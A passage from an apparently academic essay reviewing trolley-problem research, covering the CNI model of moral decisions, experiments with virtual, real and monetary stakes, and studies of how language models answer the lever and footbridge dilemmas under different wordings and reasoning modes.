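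The model treats an answer as the result of up to three steps. With probability C, consequences decide it. If they don't, the norm decides it with probability N. If neither does, the person does nothing with probability I and acts with probability 1 - I. An act that a norm forbids but that does more good than harm, such as the push, therefore has the probability

$$P(\text{act}) = C + (1-C)(1-N)(1-I)$$

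Suppose, with invented numbers, that C is 0.3, N is 0.5 and I is 0.6. The probability of acting is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.44. The same reasoning gives the other three probabilities:

| Norm | More good than harm | More harm than good |
|---|---|---|
| Forbids the act | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| Requires the act | 0.79 | 0.49 |

Researchers work in the other direction, estimating the parameters from the observed answers. In this example, C is the gap between the columns, 0.44 - 0.14 = 0.30. A second group with C = 0.2, N = 0.5 and I = 0.4 would also act 44% of the time in the ordinary sacrificial dilemma. This group cares less about results but is readier to act, which researchers can see only from the other versions of the dilemma. For example, when a forbidden act does more harm than good, the second group acts 24% of the time and the first group 14%.

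C doesn't measure how much each additional life matters, because the standard test only compares cases where acting does net good with cases where it does net harm. A researcher could estimate the parameters once with five lives at stake and again with 500. If C rose from 0.3 to 0.6 in the first group, meaning that more answers depended on results, the group's probability of acting would rise from 0.44 to 0.68. If N fell to zero instead, meaning that no answers depended on the norm, the probability would rise to 0.58.

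Baron and Goodwin (2020), in *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, object that participants often disagree with the researchers about what the norms and consequences are. The model can estimate all three parameters only if some answers go against both the norm and the consequences. In one of the original experiments, when both supposedly opposed an act, 29% of answers still approved it, and when both supposedly favoured an act, 32% rejected it.

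Baron and Goodwin asked 100 people to judge the norms and consequences for themselves. In two scenarios from the original set, between 26% and 40% of answers went against both the norms and the consequences as the researchers had classified them, but only 4% to 9% did so as the participants judged them. In one scenario, a student had a contagious virus, and a drug would stop it from spreading but kill her. Some participants suggested quarantining her instead, an option the researchers had left out, so they hadn't ignored the norms and consequences.

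Baron and Goodwin also argue that a preference for inaction is part of deontology, as in the rule "first, do no harm", so it shouldn't count as a separate explanation. Replying in *On the validity of the CNI model of moral decision-making*, Gawronski, Conway and colleagues (2020) agree that this preference can be deontological but say it still produces a different pattern of answers from following norms. They also say that N describes only how much answers differ between forbidden and required acts, not what participants were thinking.

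In a rejoinder, Baron and Goodwin (2021) concede that the model fits the data well, but point out that a model can fit well and still give wrong parameter estimates. They imagine a health provider choosing between a cancer test for everyone, which would save 1,000 lives, and a better test for a random half, which would save 1,100. If people split evenly between equality and saving more lives, and nobody chooses an option that is worse on both, then C is 0.5 and N is 1. Researchers then can't estimate I, because the formula multiplies it by 1 - N, which is zero.

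The reply is a good defence of the model as a description of people's answers. It is less useful for finding out whether a person refused to push because of a rule, since that depends on what the person thought the rule was. Asking participants directly how they see the norms and consequences, as Baron and Goodwin did, is an easy improvement, although some people may adjust their views to match the choice they have already made.

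### Why an answer might not change with the numbers

A participant who refuses to push the man whether five, ten or fifteen people are on the track may believe that pushing him is wrong no matter how many lives it would save, or that it is acceptable only to save far more than fifteen.

She may also doubt that pushing the man would work. If she thinks his body has a 5% chance of stopping the trolley, pushing him would save an average of 0.75 people when fifteen are in danger, which is fewer than the one it kills. With 500 in danger it would save an average of 25, so the same 5% estimate can explain why she refuses at fifteen but can hardly explain a refusal at 500. But her doubt may grow with the numbers, because it is hard to picture one body stopping a trolley that would otherwise kill 500 people. A researcher could make the number believable by replacing the trolley with a bomb, but that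 would also change the act.

Fuller descriptions, like those Kusev and colleagues tested, might reduce such doubts. In a choice between one life and five, the fuller descriptions made the odds of choosing to save the five nearly 20 times higher, according to the Psychonomic Society. An increase of that size would raise acceptance from 20% to 83% (author's arithmetic).

A third possibility is that people barely notice the number. Five deaths and fifteen deaths are both terrible, and someone who reads only one version has nothing to compare it with. Bartels (2008) found that the total amount of harm influenced approval when participants judged doing harm and allowing harm side by side. People may also respond to the number without changing their answer. *Dual processes and moral conflict* offers evidence that people who give deontological answers still intuitively sense the utilitarian considerations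 against those answers.

A better study would give each participant either the switch or the push and vary the number saved from two to several thousand. Some participants would see a single number and others the whole series. All of them would estimate the chance that the plan works, and the researchers would vary how believable the plan is, for example by describing successful tests of the method. They would also ask a question involving no killing, such as how much a bystander should risk his own life to save the group.

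| Why the answer stays the same | Risk worth taking to save more people | Effect of a more believable plan | Effect of seeing all the numbers together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm constraint | Higher | None | None |
| Doubt about the plan | Higher | Accepts it for fewer lives | Little |
| Numbers barely register | About the same, if she sees only one number | Little | Answers start to depend on the number |

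The study would need nearly 800 people in each of four groups to detect a ten-point difference between how much the number of lives at stake changes approval of the push and how much it changes approval of the switch. This assumes approval near 50% and the usual 80% chance of finding a real difference (author's arithmetic). More groups could judge the versions with a sleeping and a waking guard, to show how much the lie raises the number of lives people require before they approve.

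## What people do when they must act

Researchers cannot ethically stage a real trolley dilemma, so they have simulated it in virtual reality or given people real choices that involve only small harms. In virtual reality, most people pushed the man, although very few of those who only read about the dilemma approved of pushing him. Results from the experiments with real harms are less consistent.

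### Pushing a virtual man

Navarrete and colleagues built the switch case in virtual reality in 2012. *Virtual Morality* (Francis, Howard and colleagues, 2016) reports that most people in that study chose to save the larger group, both when they had to act and when they only gave a judgement. People who were more physically aroused, as measured by skin conductance, were less likely to do so. This fits the dual-process theory, which holds that strong emotion makes people less likely to choose the utilitarian answer.

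Francis and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to build the footbridge case in virtual reality. Participants wore a headset and stood on a virtual bridge behind a large man, with five people on the track ahead. A voice warned them that a train was coming. About 25 seconds later, it told them that they could push the large person onto the track if they wanted to save the others, and that it was their choice. They then had ten seconds to push him with a joystick or do nothing. Either way, they stayed in the simulation to see whom the train hit.

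Francis and colleagues randomly assigned other participants to read the footbridge case along with nine other dilemmas. These participants said whether pushing the man was acceptable and whether they would do it. The researchers ran the experiment first with 40 students and then with 60 members of the public, half in each condition. The first two rows of this table show the results, and the other two come from later experiments described below.

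| How people acted | Number acting | Acted | Readers who found it acceptable | Readers who said they would do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joystick, students | 20 | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Joystick, general public | 30 | 63% | 10% | 10% |
| Human-shaped sculpture, general public | 25 | 56% | 10% (same readers as above) | 10% (same readers as above) |
| Robot arm, average over 15 written dilemmas | 20 | 54% | 33% | 41% |

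The gap between acting and judging is far too large to be due to chance, even with such small groups. Francis and colleagues explain it with psychologist Fiery Cushman's theory that people value actions and outcomes separately. A reader has to imagine the five deaths, whereas someone in the headset can see the five people on the track. Letting them die therefore feels worse to the person in the headset, which may outweigh the dislike of pushing.

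But the two groups differed in more than what they could see. The voice mentioned saving people but not that the man would die, while the written version mentioned both. The voice also suggested the push, which some participants may have taken as a hint to do it. Everyone wearing a headset had also just done a warm-up task in which they pushed a virtual object when they heard a tone.

Francis and colleagues tested whether the joystick itself encouraged pushing. They had 40 more students answer ten written dilemmas, half with a joystick and half with a keyboard, and found no difference. This suggests that the joystick did not encourage pushing, but the test did not cover the voice or the warm-up. They also found that most people who pushed did so before the people on the track began to shout, and that people who played more video games were no more likely to push.

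In the experiment with the general public, the people who wore the headset also scored much higher on a psychopathy questionnaire than the readers, despite random assignment. This probably doesn't explain the result, because the scores didn't predict who pushed, and the two groups of students showed the same gap even though their average scores on the main scale were identical.

The more basic problem is that pushing a virtual man hurts nobody. A participant might push him out of curiosity or because standing still for ten seconds is boring. The participants' hearts sped up by about five beats a minute, so the scene affected them, but the researchers took the second reading after the train had hit someone, which could raise anyone's pulse whatever they had chosen. Francis and colleagues say they don't aim to predict what people would do in real life.

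### Pushing something solid

Moving a joystick takes hardly any strength, so the first experiments left out most of the personal force that makes the footbridge case distinctive. In *Simulating Moral Actions*, Francis, Terbeck and colleagues (2017) replaced the joystick with a sculpture of a large person's back. They made it from foam and silicone, dressed it and heated it to feel like a body. Rubber parts kept it upright if the participant pushed hesitantly, but a hard enough push knocked it over, and the virtual man fell off the bridge at the same moment.

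The 25 participants were visitors to a public event at Plymouth University. They did not see the sculpture beforehand, but the researchers invited them to touch the person in front of them before they had to decide. Fourteen pushed him off the bridge.

If people dislike using personal force as much as the surveys suggest, fewer should push when they have to shove a warm body than when they move a joystick. The share who pushed was 7 percentage points lower, but the samples are so small that the true effect could be anything from a drop of 33 points to a rise of 19 (author's arithmetic). Francis and colleagues also compared these visitors with people they had tested earlier in a laboratory, rather than assigning people to the two groups at random. The experiment shows that having to push something that feels human doesn't stop most people from pushing in a simulation.

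In another experiment, 20 students read 15 dilemmas involving personal force and answered with a robot arm. They pushed its handle forward against resistance to harm the victim or pulled it back to refuse. On average, they chose the harmful act in 54% of the dilemmas. Among students who answered by keyboard, the average was 33% when they were asked whether the act was acceptable and 41% when they were asked whether they would do it. The difference between 54% and 41% could be due to chance (p = 0.055).

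This experiment had no pictures or voice, and the gap between acting and judging was much smaller than in virtual reality, which suggests that the pictures and voice caused a good part of the gap there. The comparison is rough, since the robot-arm figures are averages over 15 dilemmas and the virtual-reality figures come from only one. The students also had to move the arm to refuse, whereas people on the virtual footbridge could refuse by doing nothing.

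### Taking away meals

*Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment* describes an experiment in which Natalie Gold, Andrew Colman and Briony Pulford gave people real decisions about children in an orphanage in northern Uganda. Participants saw photographs and short biographies of some of the children, and knew that their decisions would affect a donation to the orphanage. In a computer animation, five children were about to lose a meal. A participant could click a switch so that one other child lost a meal instead.

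In *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, Colman, Gold and Pulford report that 80% of British and 49% of Chinese participants clicked the switch when the choice was real. Among others given an imaginary choice, 91% and 73% said they would. In both countries, a smaller share acted than said they would, which is the reverse of the pattern in virtual reality.

In 2015 the same three researchers added a version modelled on the footbridge case, in which participants could save the five meals by dragging a photograph of the single child into the path of the threat. Participants thought this less permissible than clicking the switch, much as people do in surveys, but they did it about as often. The difference was not statistically significant, though as Colman and colleagues warn, this doesn't prove there was no difference. Participants' judgements of whether the act was right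 were also related to what they did.

Gold, Pulford and Colman (2014) also used money in *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*. People judged decisions that others were really making in the laboratory, which could cause quiz participants to lose their winnings. They judged these real decisions differently from the same decisions in a story. So people can respond differently to a real case even when they only judge it and don't have to act.

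Dragging a photograph is a very mild kind of push, and losing one meal is far less serious than dying. Bostyn has also objected that the children would not have had the extra meals without the experiment. The orphanage ended up better off whatever a participant chose, and the child who lost a meal was on another continent and would not have eaten it until weeks later.

### Shocking a mouse

In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (2018), Bostyn and two colleagues at Ghent University wanted the potential victims to be in the room. They showed students two cages wired to an electroshock machine, one holding five mice and the other holding one. An experimenter said the five mice would get a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. The experimenters never intended to shock any mice, and nothing happened when the timer ran out.

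Of the 192 students who faced the cages, 84% pressed the button. Another 83 students read about the same set-up, and 66% of them said they would press it. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.017), and it goes in the opposite direction to the one in the meals experiment.

All the students had also rated ten ordinary hypothetical dilemmas. Among those who only imagined the mice, students who more strongly preferred the utilitarian answer in these dilemmas were more willing to press the button (an odds ratio of 2.14, where 1 would mean no connection). The connection was weaker for those who faced real cages, and could easily have been due to chance (1.35, p = 0.41). Still, those who preferred the utilitarian answer pressed the button sooner, had fewer doubts and were less uncomfortable. Bostyn concluded that research on hypothetical dilemmas has "little predictive value for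 actual behavior".

Evans and Brandt objected to this conclusion because a clear connection in one group and an unclear one in another don't establish that the two connections differ. When they tested the difference directly, it was not significant. Bostyn accepted this but replied that the study was too small for such a test, though large enough to detect a strong connection in the real-life group. However, the published figures for that group are compatible with a true odds ratio of anything from about 0.7 to 2.7 (author's arithmetic). That range includes 2.14, the odds ratio for the imaginary choices, so the real choices may have been just as predictable.

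Timing could also have weakened the connection. The students who imagined the mice did so right after rating the ten dilemmas, while the others came to the laboratory one or two weeks later. Only 16% of the students in front of the cages did not press the button, so there were also few refusals to predict.

Plunkett and Greene made two other objections. The students had rated both the utilitarian and the deontological option in each dilemma, and Plunkett and Greene subtracted one rating from the other. The resulting score fell just short of significantly predicting the real choices, but was significant in a test that looked only for a connection in the expected direction. This borderline result gives little support to either side. Bostyn replied that the two ratings vary by different amounts and should not be combined this way, and that his original analysis had already included both.

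Their second objection was that trolley dilemmas are meant to uncover processes that people share, such as whatever makes a push seem worse than a lever, and not to sort people into types. This is a good defence of the surveys, because personal force can affect nearly everyone's judgement even if people's answers do little to predict what they would do in a laboratory. Bostyn answered that comparing a real dilemma with an imaginary one also studies shared processes. That is fair, but it supports his finding about the 84% and the 66% more than his claim about prediction.

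Colman and colleagues add that Bostyn never asked whether it was right to shock the single mouse. He compared what students did with what others said they would do, and with ratings of different dilemmas, so we can't tell from the study whether people act against their own judgement of the case they face. Bialek and two colleagues (2019) defend hypothetical dilemmas on other grounds. Few of us ever have to make such a decision, but we all judge people who do, and the dilemmas can help explain those judgements.

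### Whether the students believed it

Colman and colleagues also object that the experimenters deceived the students. Experimental economists have banned deception since the 1990s, partly because people who learn of it become suspicious in later studies. Deception may also fail without the experimenters noticing. Colman and colleagues wonder whether the students really expected the mice to get shocks, because many people now know about Milgram's experiments, which tricked participants into thinking they were giving another person electric shocks.

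Bostyn had asked the students whether they believed the set-up. Only 12 were completely certain that no mouse would get a shock, and most felt very uncomfortable. Leaving out the sceptics did not change the results. He also argued that the trick itself did not make the set-up less believable, because the students would have been no more convinced while deciding if the experimenters had really shocked the mice when the timer ran out.

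That last argument is right, but it doesn't settle whether the students were convinced. On average they said they had been 55% sure that no shock would come. They gave this figure after the timer had run out and nothing had happened, so hindsight may have raised it. Even if the figure is accurate, such doubt lowers the expected harm to the five mice and to the single mouse by the same proportion. It makes the choice matter less without favouring either cage. However, a student who suspects a trick may care more about looking sensible to the experimenter, who stayed in the room.

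### Real shocks to people

Bostyn and a larger team later removed the trick and used human victims. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (2025), 794 participants across two studies decided who would get a painful but safe electric shock. Three people working with the researchers sat with electrodes on their wrists. If the participant did nothing, two of them would get a shock. The participant could spare those two only by redirecting the shock to the third.

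Participants did this by walking up to the third person, looking them in the eye and pressing a button on their shoulder, Bostyn writes in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, an essay about the research. Two weeks earlier, the same participants had answered hypothetical dilemmas. Their answers predicted their real choices "moderately" according to the research paper and only very modestly according to the essay. This study had far more participants than the mouse study, so it is better evidence that hypothetical answers are somewhat useful for predicting behaviour.

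Neither physical closeness to the people at risk nor the sex of those people made a significant difference to what participants chose. The closeness result agrees with the survey by Greene and colleagues, in which people rated the nearby and distant trapdoors about equally. This result doesn't show whether force would have mattered, because pressing the shoulder button involved contact but almost no force.

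After watching the shocks, participants faced the same choice again, and about a third of them switched, mostly to spread the pain more evenly. Bostyn adds that a participant's first choice did not predict the second. Some participants gave reasons that fit neither utilitarianism nor a rule against harm. One thought the pair at least had each other, whereas the third person was already unlucky to be sitting alone. Another did not want to be responsible for choosing the victim and preferred to leave it to fate.

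This kind of fairness can't arise in an ordinary trolley problem, because the victim dies and the choice is made only once. Repeated choices are therefore a poor guide to the footbridge case, but they show a risk with agents that face many decisions. Ecoffet and Lehman's agent scores each harm separately, so nothing in its scoring would stop it from sacrificing the same person every time.

Redirecting the shock also spared only one person on balance, a smaller benefit than in most trolley problems. Ryazanov and colleagues found that people are much less willing to sacrifice one person to save two than to save a hundred. A larger share might therefore redirect a shock away from five people.

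### One dollar on the track

*Consequential Ethical Dilemmas* (Dickinson, 2026), the newest of these studies and a discussion paper from the labour economics network IZA, replaces the people on the tracks with bags of money. Each bag stood for another participant's $1 bonus, and the trolley destroyed any bag it hit. The 301 participants decided whether to pull the lever in 15 scenarios, with zero, one, three or five bags on each track. Dickinson then picked scenarios and decision-makers at random and paid the bonuses based on those decisions. Decision-makers always kept their own dollar.

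All the participants had answered six hypothetical trolley problems four or five years earlier. Those who had consistently chosen the better outcome then were about 13 percentage points more likely to do so with real bonuses, after allowing for age, sex and several other differences. In the six scenarios with unequal numbers of bags and at least one on each track, the only ones that resemble a trolley problem, this difference fell to about 7 points and was no longer clear (p = 0.058, testing only for a connection in the expected direction).

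It is also doubtful whether this measures willingness to break a moral rule. Only 14 of the 301 people ever left the lever alone when pulling it would have saved more bonuses. But 40 people chose the worse outcome in at least one of the six scenarios, so at least 26 pulled the lever when doing so destroyed more bonuses (author's arithmetic from the published percentages). Neither a utilitarian nor a deontologist would do that. Some of these people may have been spiteful, and others inattentive.

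Attention would also help explain why people who did well on a test of cognitive reflection, whose questions have tempting but wrong answers, were more likely to choose the better outcome. They were particularly careful not to pull the lever when it would do more harm or make no difference. Dickinson suggests that cognitive reflection may link people's hypothetical choices to their real ones.

Nearly everyone pulled the lever whenever it saved even one more bonus, so the experiment can show little about whether larger numbers make people more willing to act. The constraint against taking a stranger's dollar is probably so weak that saving two dollars overrides it, and a person could accept that trade but still refuse to kill one person to save a thousand.

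### The missing push and the missing lie

It is unclear whether real stakes make people more or less willing to act than they are when they only imagine the choice. People were more willing in the experiment with mice, but less willing in the one with meals, and Bénabou and colleagues found no clear difference in their trolley problem with real patients. Colman and colleagues suggest that people in a calm state misjudge how they will behave in an emotional one. They could err in either direction, so this explanation doesn't predict which experiment will give which result.

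None of these experiments had participants use physical force on a person who would really suffer. Pushing the sculpture took real force, but there was no victim. In Ghent, participants caused volunteers real pain, but they did it by pressing a button. We therefore have no direct evidence of how many people would push a real man to save others, and the 56% to 70% who pushed a virtual one are a poor estimate.

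None of these studies had participants lie to save others, either. The closest is the game in which Bénabou and colleagues' participants could lie to earn money for a children's charity. Bostyn did not test white lies, though he remarked in a reply to his critics that every white lie is a trolley-style decision because it weighs an active wrong against a greater good. A white lie also does not make a second, worse act possible.

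Researchers could easily add a virtual guard to the footbridge. Participants would have to lie to him out loud before they could reach the large man, and researchers could count how many lied but then did not push. Nobody would really be deceived, though, because the guard has no beliefs, just as nobody dies when the virtual man falls. To study a real lie, researchers could seat another participant beside Dickinson's lever and assign them to protect the single bonus. The decision-maker would have to mislead this guard to reach the lever, then decide whether to pull it. The stakes would still be only a few dollars, but the decision-maker would deceive a real person, and the experimenters would not have to deceive anyone.

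## Language models asked whether to push

Researchers can put the footbridge case to a language model thousands of times in an afternoon for a few dollars. Most models tested accept pulling the lever but reject the push. But the answers depend heavily on how the researcher asks. After researchers changed a few words of the question, one model went from almost never accepting the push to accepting it 92% of the time.

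### Whether reasoning makes the answers more utilitarian

According to dual-process theory, people need deliberate reasoning to accept a harmful sacrifice. Some language models, called reasoning models, do something that looks like deliberation: they generate intermediate text before they answer. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* (Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl, 2026) compares two OpenAI models from 2024, the reasoning model o1-mini and the non-reasoning model GPT-4o.

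Pfeffer and colleagues named the dilemma in their prompt without describing it. They asked "Should I pull the lever?" or the equivalent question about pushing, and required a yes or no along with the number of people who would die. They sent each question to each model 1,000 times. GPT-4o answered yes to the lever 42% of the time and never answered yes to the push. For o1-mini, the rates were 99% for the lever and 40% for the push. Pfeffer and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT gives "decisively more utilitarian answers" as its capacity grows.

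Two models are weak evidence for that conclusion, because they differ in more than reasoning. o1-mini also seems to have been unusual. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2025) gave many models the Moral Machine's dilemmas about self-driving cars. The number of people at risk almost completely determined o1-mini's choices, while the choices of o1, a larger reasoning model, were much like GPT-4o's.

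### When a model doesn't answer

*How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) repeated the experiment in March 2026 with GPT-4o, the smaller non-reasoning model GPT-4o-mini, and the reasoning models o3-mini and o3. OpenAI had retired o1-mini, and o3-mini is its closest successor. The table shows the models' answers to the footbridge question with the original wording, including the answers Pfeffer and colleagues got from o1-mini. The author calculated the last column.

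| Model | Yes | No | No clear answer | Yes, as a share of clear answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.1% | 96.1% | 3.8% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.7% | 92.3% | 0% | 8% |
| o1-mini | 40.1% | 19.4% | 40.5% | 67% |
| o3-mini | 3.4% | 8.1% | 88.5% | 30% |
| o3 | 10.2% | 37.1% | 52.7% | 22% |

GPT-4o nearly always said no to pushing, while o3-mini usually refused to answer and hardly ever said no. Both models rarely said yes, so counting only yes answers would make them look almost equally opposed to pushing.

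A refusal takes no position on the push, unlike the deontological answer that pushing the man would be wrong. OpenAI may simply have trained the model not to give advice about killing, or a filter may have blocked the question. Himmelreich found 28 replies in the earlier data where o1-mini mistook the footbridge question for a real crisis and referred the user to mental health services. That reply would be sensible in a real crisis, and a utilitarian could recommend it too.

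Leaving out the refusals makes o1-mini look strongly in favour of pushing, at 67%, but it refused in two fifths of its replies, and we don't know how it would have answered otherwise. Refusals are also hard to identify, because many replies open with an apology for not answering and then discuss the dilemma at length. In the lever dilemma, counting these as refusals raises GPT-4o's refusal rate from 14% to 44% without changing the shares of yes and no.

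Himmelreich also found that GPT-4o's answers changed over time. With the same model version and prompt, the share of yes answers to pulling the lever fell from 30% on March 5, 2026 to 14% on March 14. He calls this instability "unnerving" and suspects that OpenAI changed its safety filters or something else in how it runs the model.

How often the model gave a clear answer probably changed more than which side it took. Among clear answers about the lever, 57% were yes in the original study and 59% in Himmelreich's first run, though the overall shares of yes were 42% and 30% (author's arithmetic). In his second run, 45% of clear answers were yes, but there were only 31 clear answers, so the drop could easily be chance.

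### How the wording changes the verdict

In the second run, Himmelreich sent each question 100 times in each of four main wordings. These were the original, one that reversed the order of "Yes or No", one that described the scene instead of naming the dilemma, and one that replaced "Should I" with "Is it morally permissible to". The table shows the results for the footbridge case. Each cell gives the percentages of yes, no and no clear answer, in that order.

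| Model | Original | Order reversed | Scene described | "Morally permissible" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 / 97 / 3 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 / 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7 / 93 / 0 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 92 / 8 / 0 |
| o3-mini | 2 / 12 / 86 | 2 / 46 / 52 | 71 / 29 / 0 | 53 / 47 / 0 |
| o3 | 5 / 40 / 55 | 6 / 66 / 28 | 43 / 27 / 30 | 9 / 88 / 3 |

When the prompt described the scene or asked what was permissible, all four models answered yes to pulling the lever at least 94% of the time. GPT-4o's rate rose from 14% to 100% and 99% with these two wordings. The two reasoning models answered yes at least 86% of the time with every wording, but so did GPT-4o-mini, which is not a reasoning model. Himmelreich concludes that reasoning made the answers about the lever more stable but not more utilitarian.

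He thinks GPT-4o scored low because it often refused to answer, and that "Should I" triggers refusals because it asks for advice. His results only partly support this. The version that described the scene also asked "Should I pull the lever?", and GPT-4o said yes every time. When he asked "Should you pull the lever?" without describing the scene, GPT-4o gave a clear answer 97% of the time, and 59% of all its answers were no. So leaving out the description seems to matter as well as asking for advice, and refusals don't account for all the answers other than yes.

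The original claim about reasoning has more support for the push. Describing the scene raised acceptance of pushing to 71% for o3-mini and 43% for o3, while both non-reasoning models stayed at zero. But o3's answers were still firmly against pushing when Himmelreich asked whether it was permissible, so its 43% depends on the wording.

Almost all the refusals disappeared when the models were asked what was permissible instead of what the user should do. In o3 they seem to have become noes, which rose from 40% to 88%. In o3-mini they split between yes, which rose from 2% to 53%, and no, which rose from 12% to 47%. If each model would have answered the original question the same way had it not refused, counting a refusal as a no would be roughly right for o3 and badly wrong for o3-mini.

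GPT-4o-mini's 92% is the hardest figure to interpret. The model tends to answer yes to questions about the lever. When Himmelreich asked whether he should *not* pull it, so that yes meant leaving it alone, the model still answered yes 91% of the time. But this tendency can't be the whole explanation, because the model answered no when he asked whether he should push.

The two questions also differ in meaning, since someone could consider a push permissible without advising it. Himmelreich treats all four wordings as attempts to measure the same disposition. That is reasonable when only the order of the answers or the description changes, but less so when "should" changes to "may".

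### The same model with and without reasoning

A fairer way to test reasoning is to switch it on and off in the same model. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) did this with five models in April 2026. Each model answered 100 moral questions, including 15 trolley-style cases, three times in an "instant" mode and three times in a "thinking" mode. The table shows how many tokens (words or parts of words) each model generated while thinking, how many of its majority verdicts changed between modes, and its instant-mode verdicts on the loop and footbridge cases.

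| Model | Average tokens of reasoning | Verdicts changed by thinking | Loop permissible? | Push permissible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | No | No |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | No | No |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | Yes | No |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | Yes | No |

Thinking changed few verdicts, and the models agreed with one another about as much with it as without it. It more often changed the moral theory a model named as the basis for its verdict, on 9% to 19% of the questions. DeepSeek moved slightly towards utilitarianism, but none of the five models changed its balance of theories by a statistically significant amount. This is evidence against the idea that thinking makes models more utilitarian in general. The evidence is weak for Claude, whose 33 tokens of reasoning amount to only a sentence or two. Gemini's reasoning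 could not be switched off completely, so its two modes differed less than a full on/off comparison would.

In instant mode, the five models disagreed on 21 questions, including the footbridge case. Thinking appeared to bring them closer together on these questions, with the average number of pairs in agreement rising from 5.4 to 6.7 out of ten. Madur warns that this result would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Some increase was also likely by chance, because Madur chose these questions because the models disagreed in instant mode. On the 79 questions where all five had agreed, thinking produced a few disagreements.

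All five models accepted the lever and called their reasoning utilitarian. Four rejected the push, called that reasoning deontological, and objected that pushing uses the stranger as a means. Claude and GPT-5.5 also rejected the loop, which fits this objection because the loop arguably uses the victim as a means too. DeepSeek and Qwen made the same objection to the push but accepted the loop. Their verdicts don't necessarily contradict each other, since some philosophers deny that the loop uses the man as a means, but an objection to personal force would fit both verdicts better than the reason they gave.

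Madur also wrote ten cases in two wordings each, and every model reached the same verdict on at least nine of the ten pairs. These newer models may well be steadier than the ones Himmelreich tested, but the apparently opposite results could also reflect differences between the tests. Madur's pairs restated the same case in equivalent terms, and the prompt always asked for a verdict, a theory and reasons. Himmelreich changed the question itself or left out the description, and a model that is consistent across paraphrases can still answer "should" differently from "may".

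### Eight models from eight companies

*Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (Neuman, Coleman and Shah, 2025) asked each model to analyse the dilemmas and pressed it for a choice if it didn't make one. Seven endorsed pulling the lever. Six of those rejected the push: GPT-5, Llama 4 Maverick, Sonar-Reasoning-Pro, Claude Opus 4.1, DeepSeek V3.1 and Grok 4. Gemini 2.5 Pro endorsed the push on the ground that the numbers were the same. Mistral Medium 3.1 declined to choose in either case, even when pressed.

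Gemini 3 Flash was also the only model to permit the push in Madur's test. Two Google models have differed from the majority in separate studies, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Google's training methods may be the reason, but neither study could test this. Both studies also tested DeepSeek V3.1, which gave the same verdicts each time.

The six rejections shouldn't be counted as six independent opinions, because the companies probably trained their models on much of the same text, and the models may have learned the same answer from it. The models also don't always put rules first. All eight, including Mistral, said that a husband may steal a drug he can't afford if his wife will die without it.

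### Copies of a model in discussion

Earlier experiments found that people in groups accept harmful sacrifices more readily than people deciding alone. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) looked for the same effect in six models: GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and QwQ. Working alone, each model first rated how acceptable the harmful choice in each dilemma was, on a scale from 1 to 7. Then two or three copies of the same model discussed each dilemma for six rounds and tried to agree. Afterwards, each copy reflected privately and gave a final rating.

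The groups gave higher ratings than single models in personal dilemmas, where someone harms the victim directly, as in the footbridge case. Their odds of giving a rating above any given point on the scale were about 1.8 times as high (author's arithmetic). Ratings did not change significantly in impersonal dilemmas, such as the switch case. All six models moved in the utilitarian direction, though the change in GPT-4.1 was clear only in groups of three.

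Copies of one model change their ratings when they talk to each other, even though they bring no new information or experience to the discussion. The discussion adds several rounds of text about the dilemma, and the instruction to reach agreement may also affect the ratings. The main comparison doesn't separate these effects from the effect of having a partner.

Keshmirian and colleagues argue that the models' ratings rise for different reasons from people's. They cite a study by Marta Rokosz and colleagues, which used the CNI model and found that human groups made more utilitarian choices only because they were more sensitive to consequences, not because they cared less about norms or were readier to act. The language models followed no single pattern. Groups of GPT-4.1 became more accepting of breaking a norm when doing so would bring the best result. Groups of Llama 3.3, according to the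 paper, became more favourable to some decisions with the worst outcomes. Keshmirian and colleagues suggest that discussion makes some models less sensitive to norms and others more impartial between strangers and people they know. The evidence for impartiality is hard to assess, because the paper reports an overall increase while most estimates for individual models are negative.

When they pooled all six models, the only significant change on the CNI dilemmas was for actions that both the norm and the consequences favoured (p = 0.045). They interpret this as greater sensitivity to consequences, as in people. But greater sensitivity should also make models more willing to break a norm for a good result, and that change should be the larger of the two. In the earlier CNI example, where C was 0.3, N 0.5 and I 0.6, raising C to 0.4 makes a beneficial act 8 percentage points more likely if the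 norm forbids it, but only 3 points more likely if the norm requires it (author's arithmetic). The pooled result is therefore poor evidence that the models resemble human groups, and the differences between individual models are more informative.

### Telling a model which theory to follow

The designer of Ecoffet and Lehman's agent can raise its credence in deontology to 1. The nearest equivalent for a language model is a written instruction. In *Human Realignment*, Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim (2025) tested whether such instructions work on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and o3-mini. They are interested in judges who might use AI for advice, since a judge is supposed to apply the principles of the law, not those of a software company.

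The models answered 41 moral dilemmas, including the switch and footbridge cases, between 25 and 100 times each in most conditions. Without any instruction, the models chose to intervene in 64% of cases on average, compared with 52% for people. The human figures come partly from visitors to a website called Absurd Trolley Problems, so they are a rough guide to public opinion.

The deontological instruction drew on the German constitutional principle of human dignity. It stated that dignity is absolute, that nobody may be treated merely as a means to an end, and that the number of lives saved is irrelevant. Germany's Constitutional Court applied this principle when it struck down a law that let the government shoot down hijacked aircraft. Another instruction was to maximise the number of lives saved, and a third allowed the model to balance dignity against saving lives.

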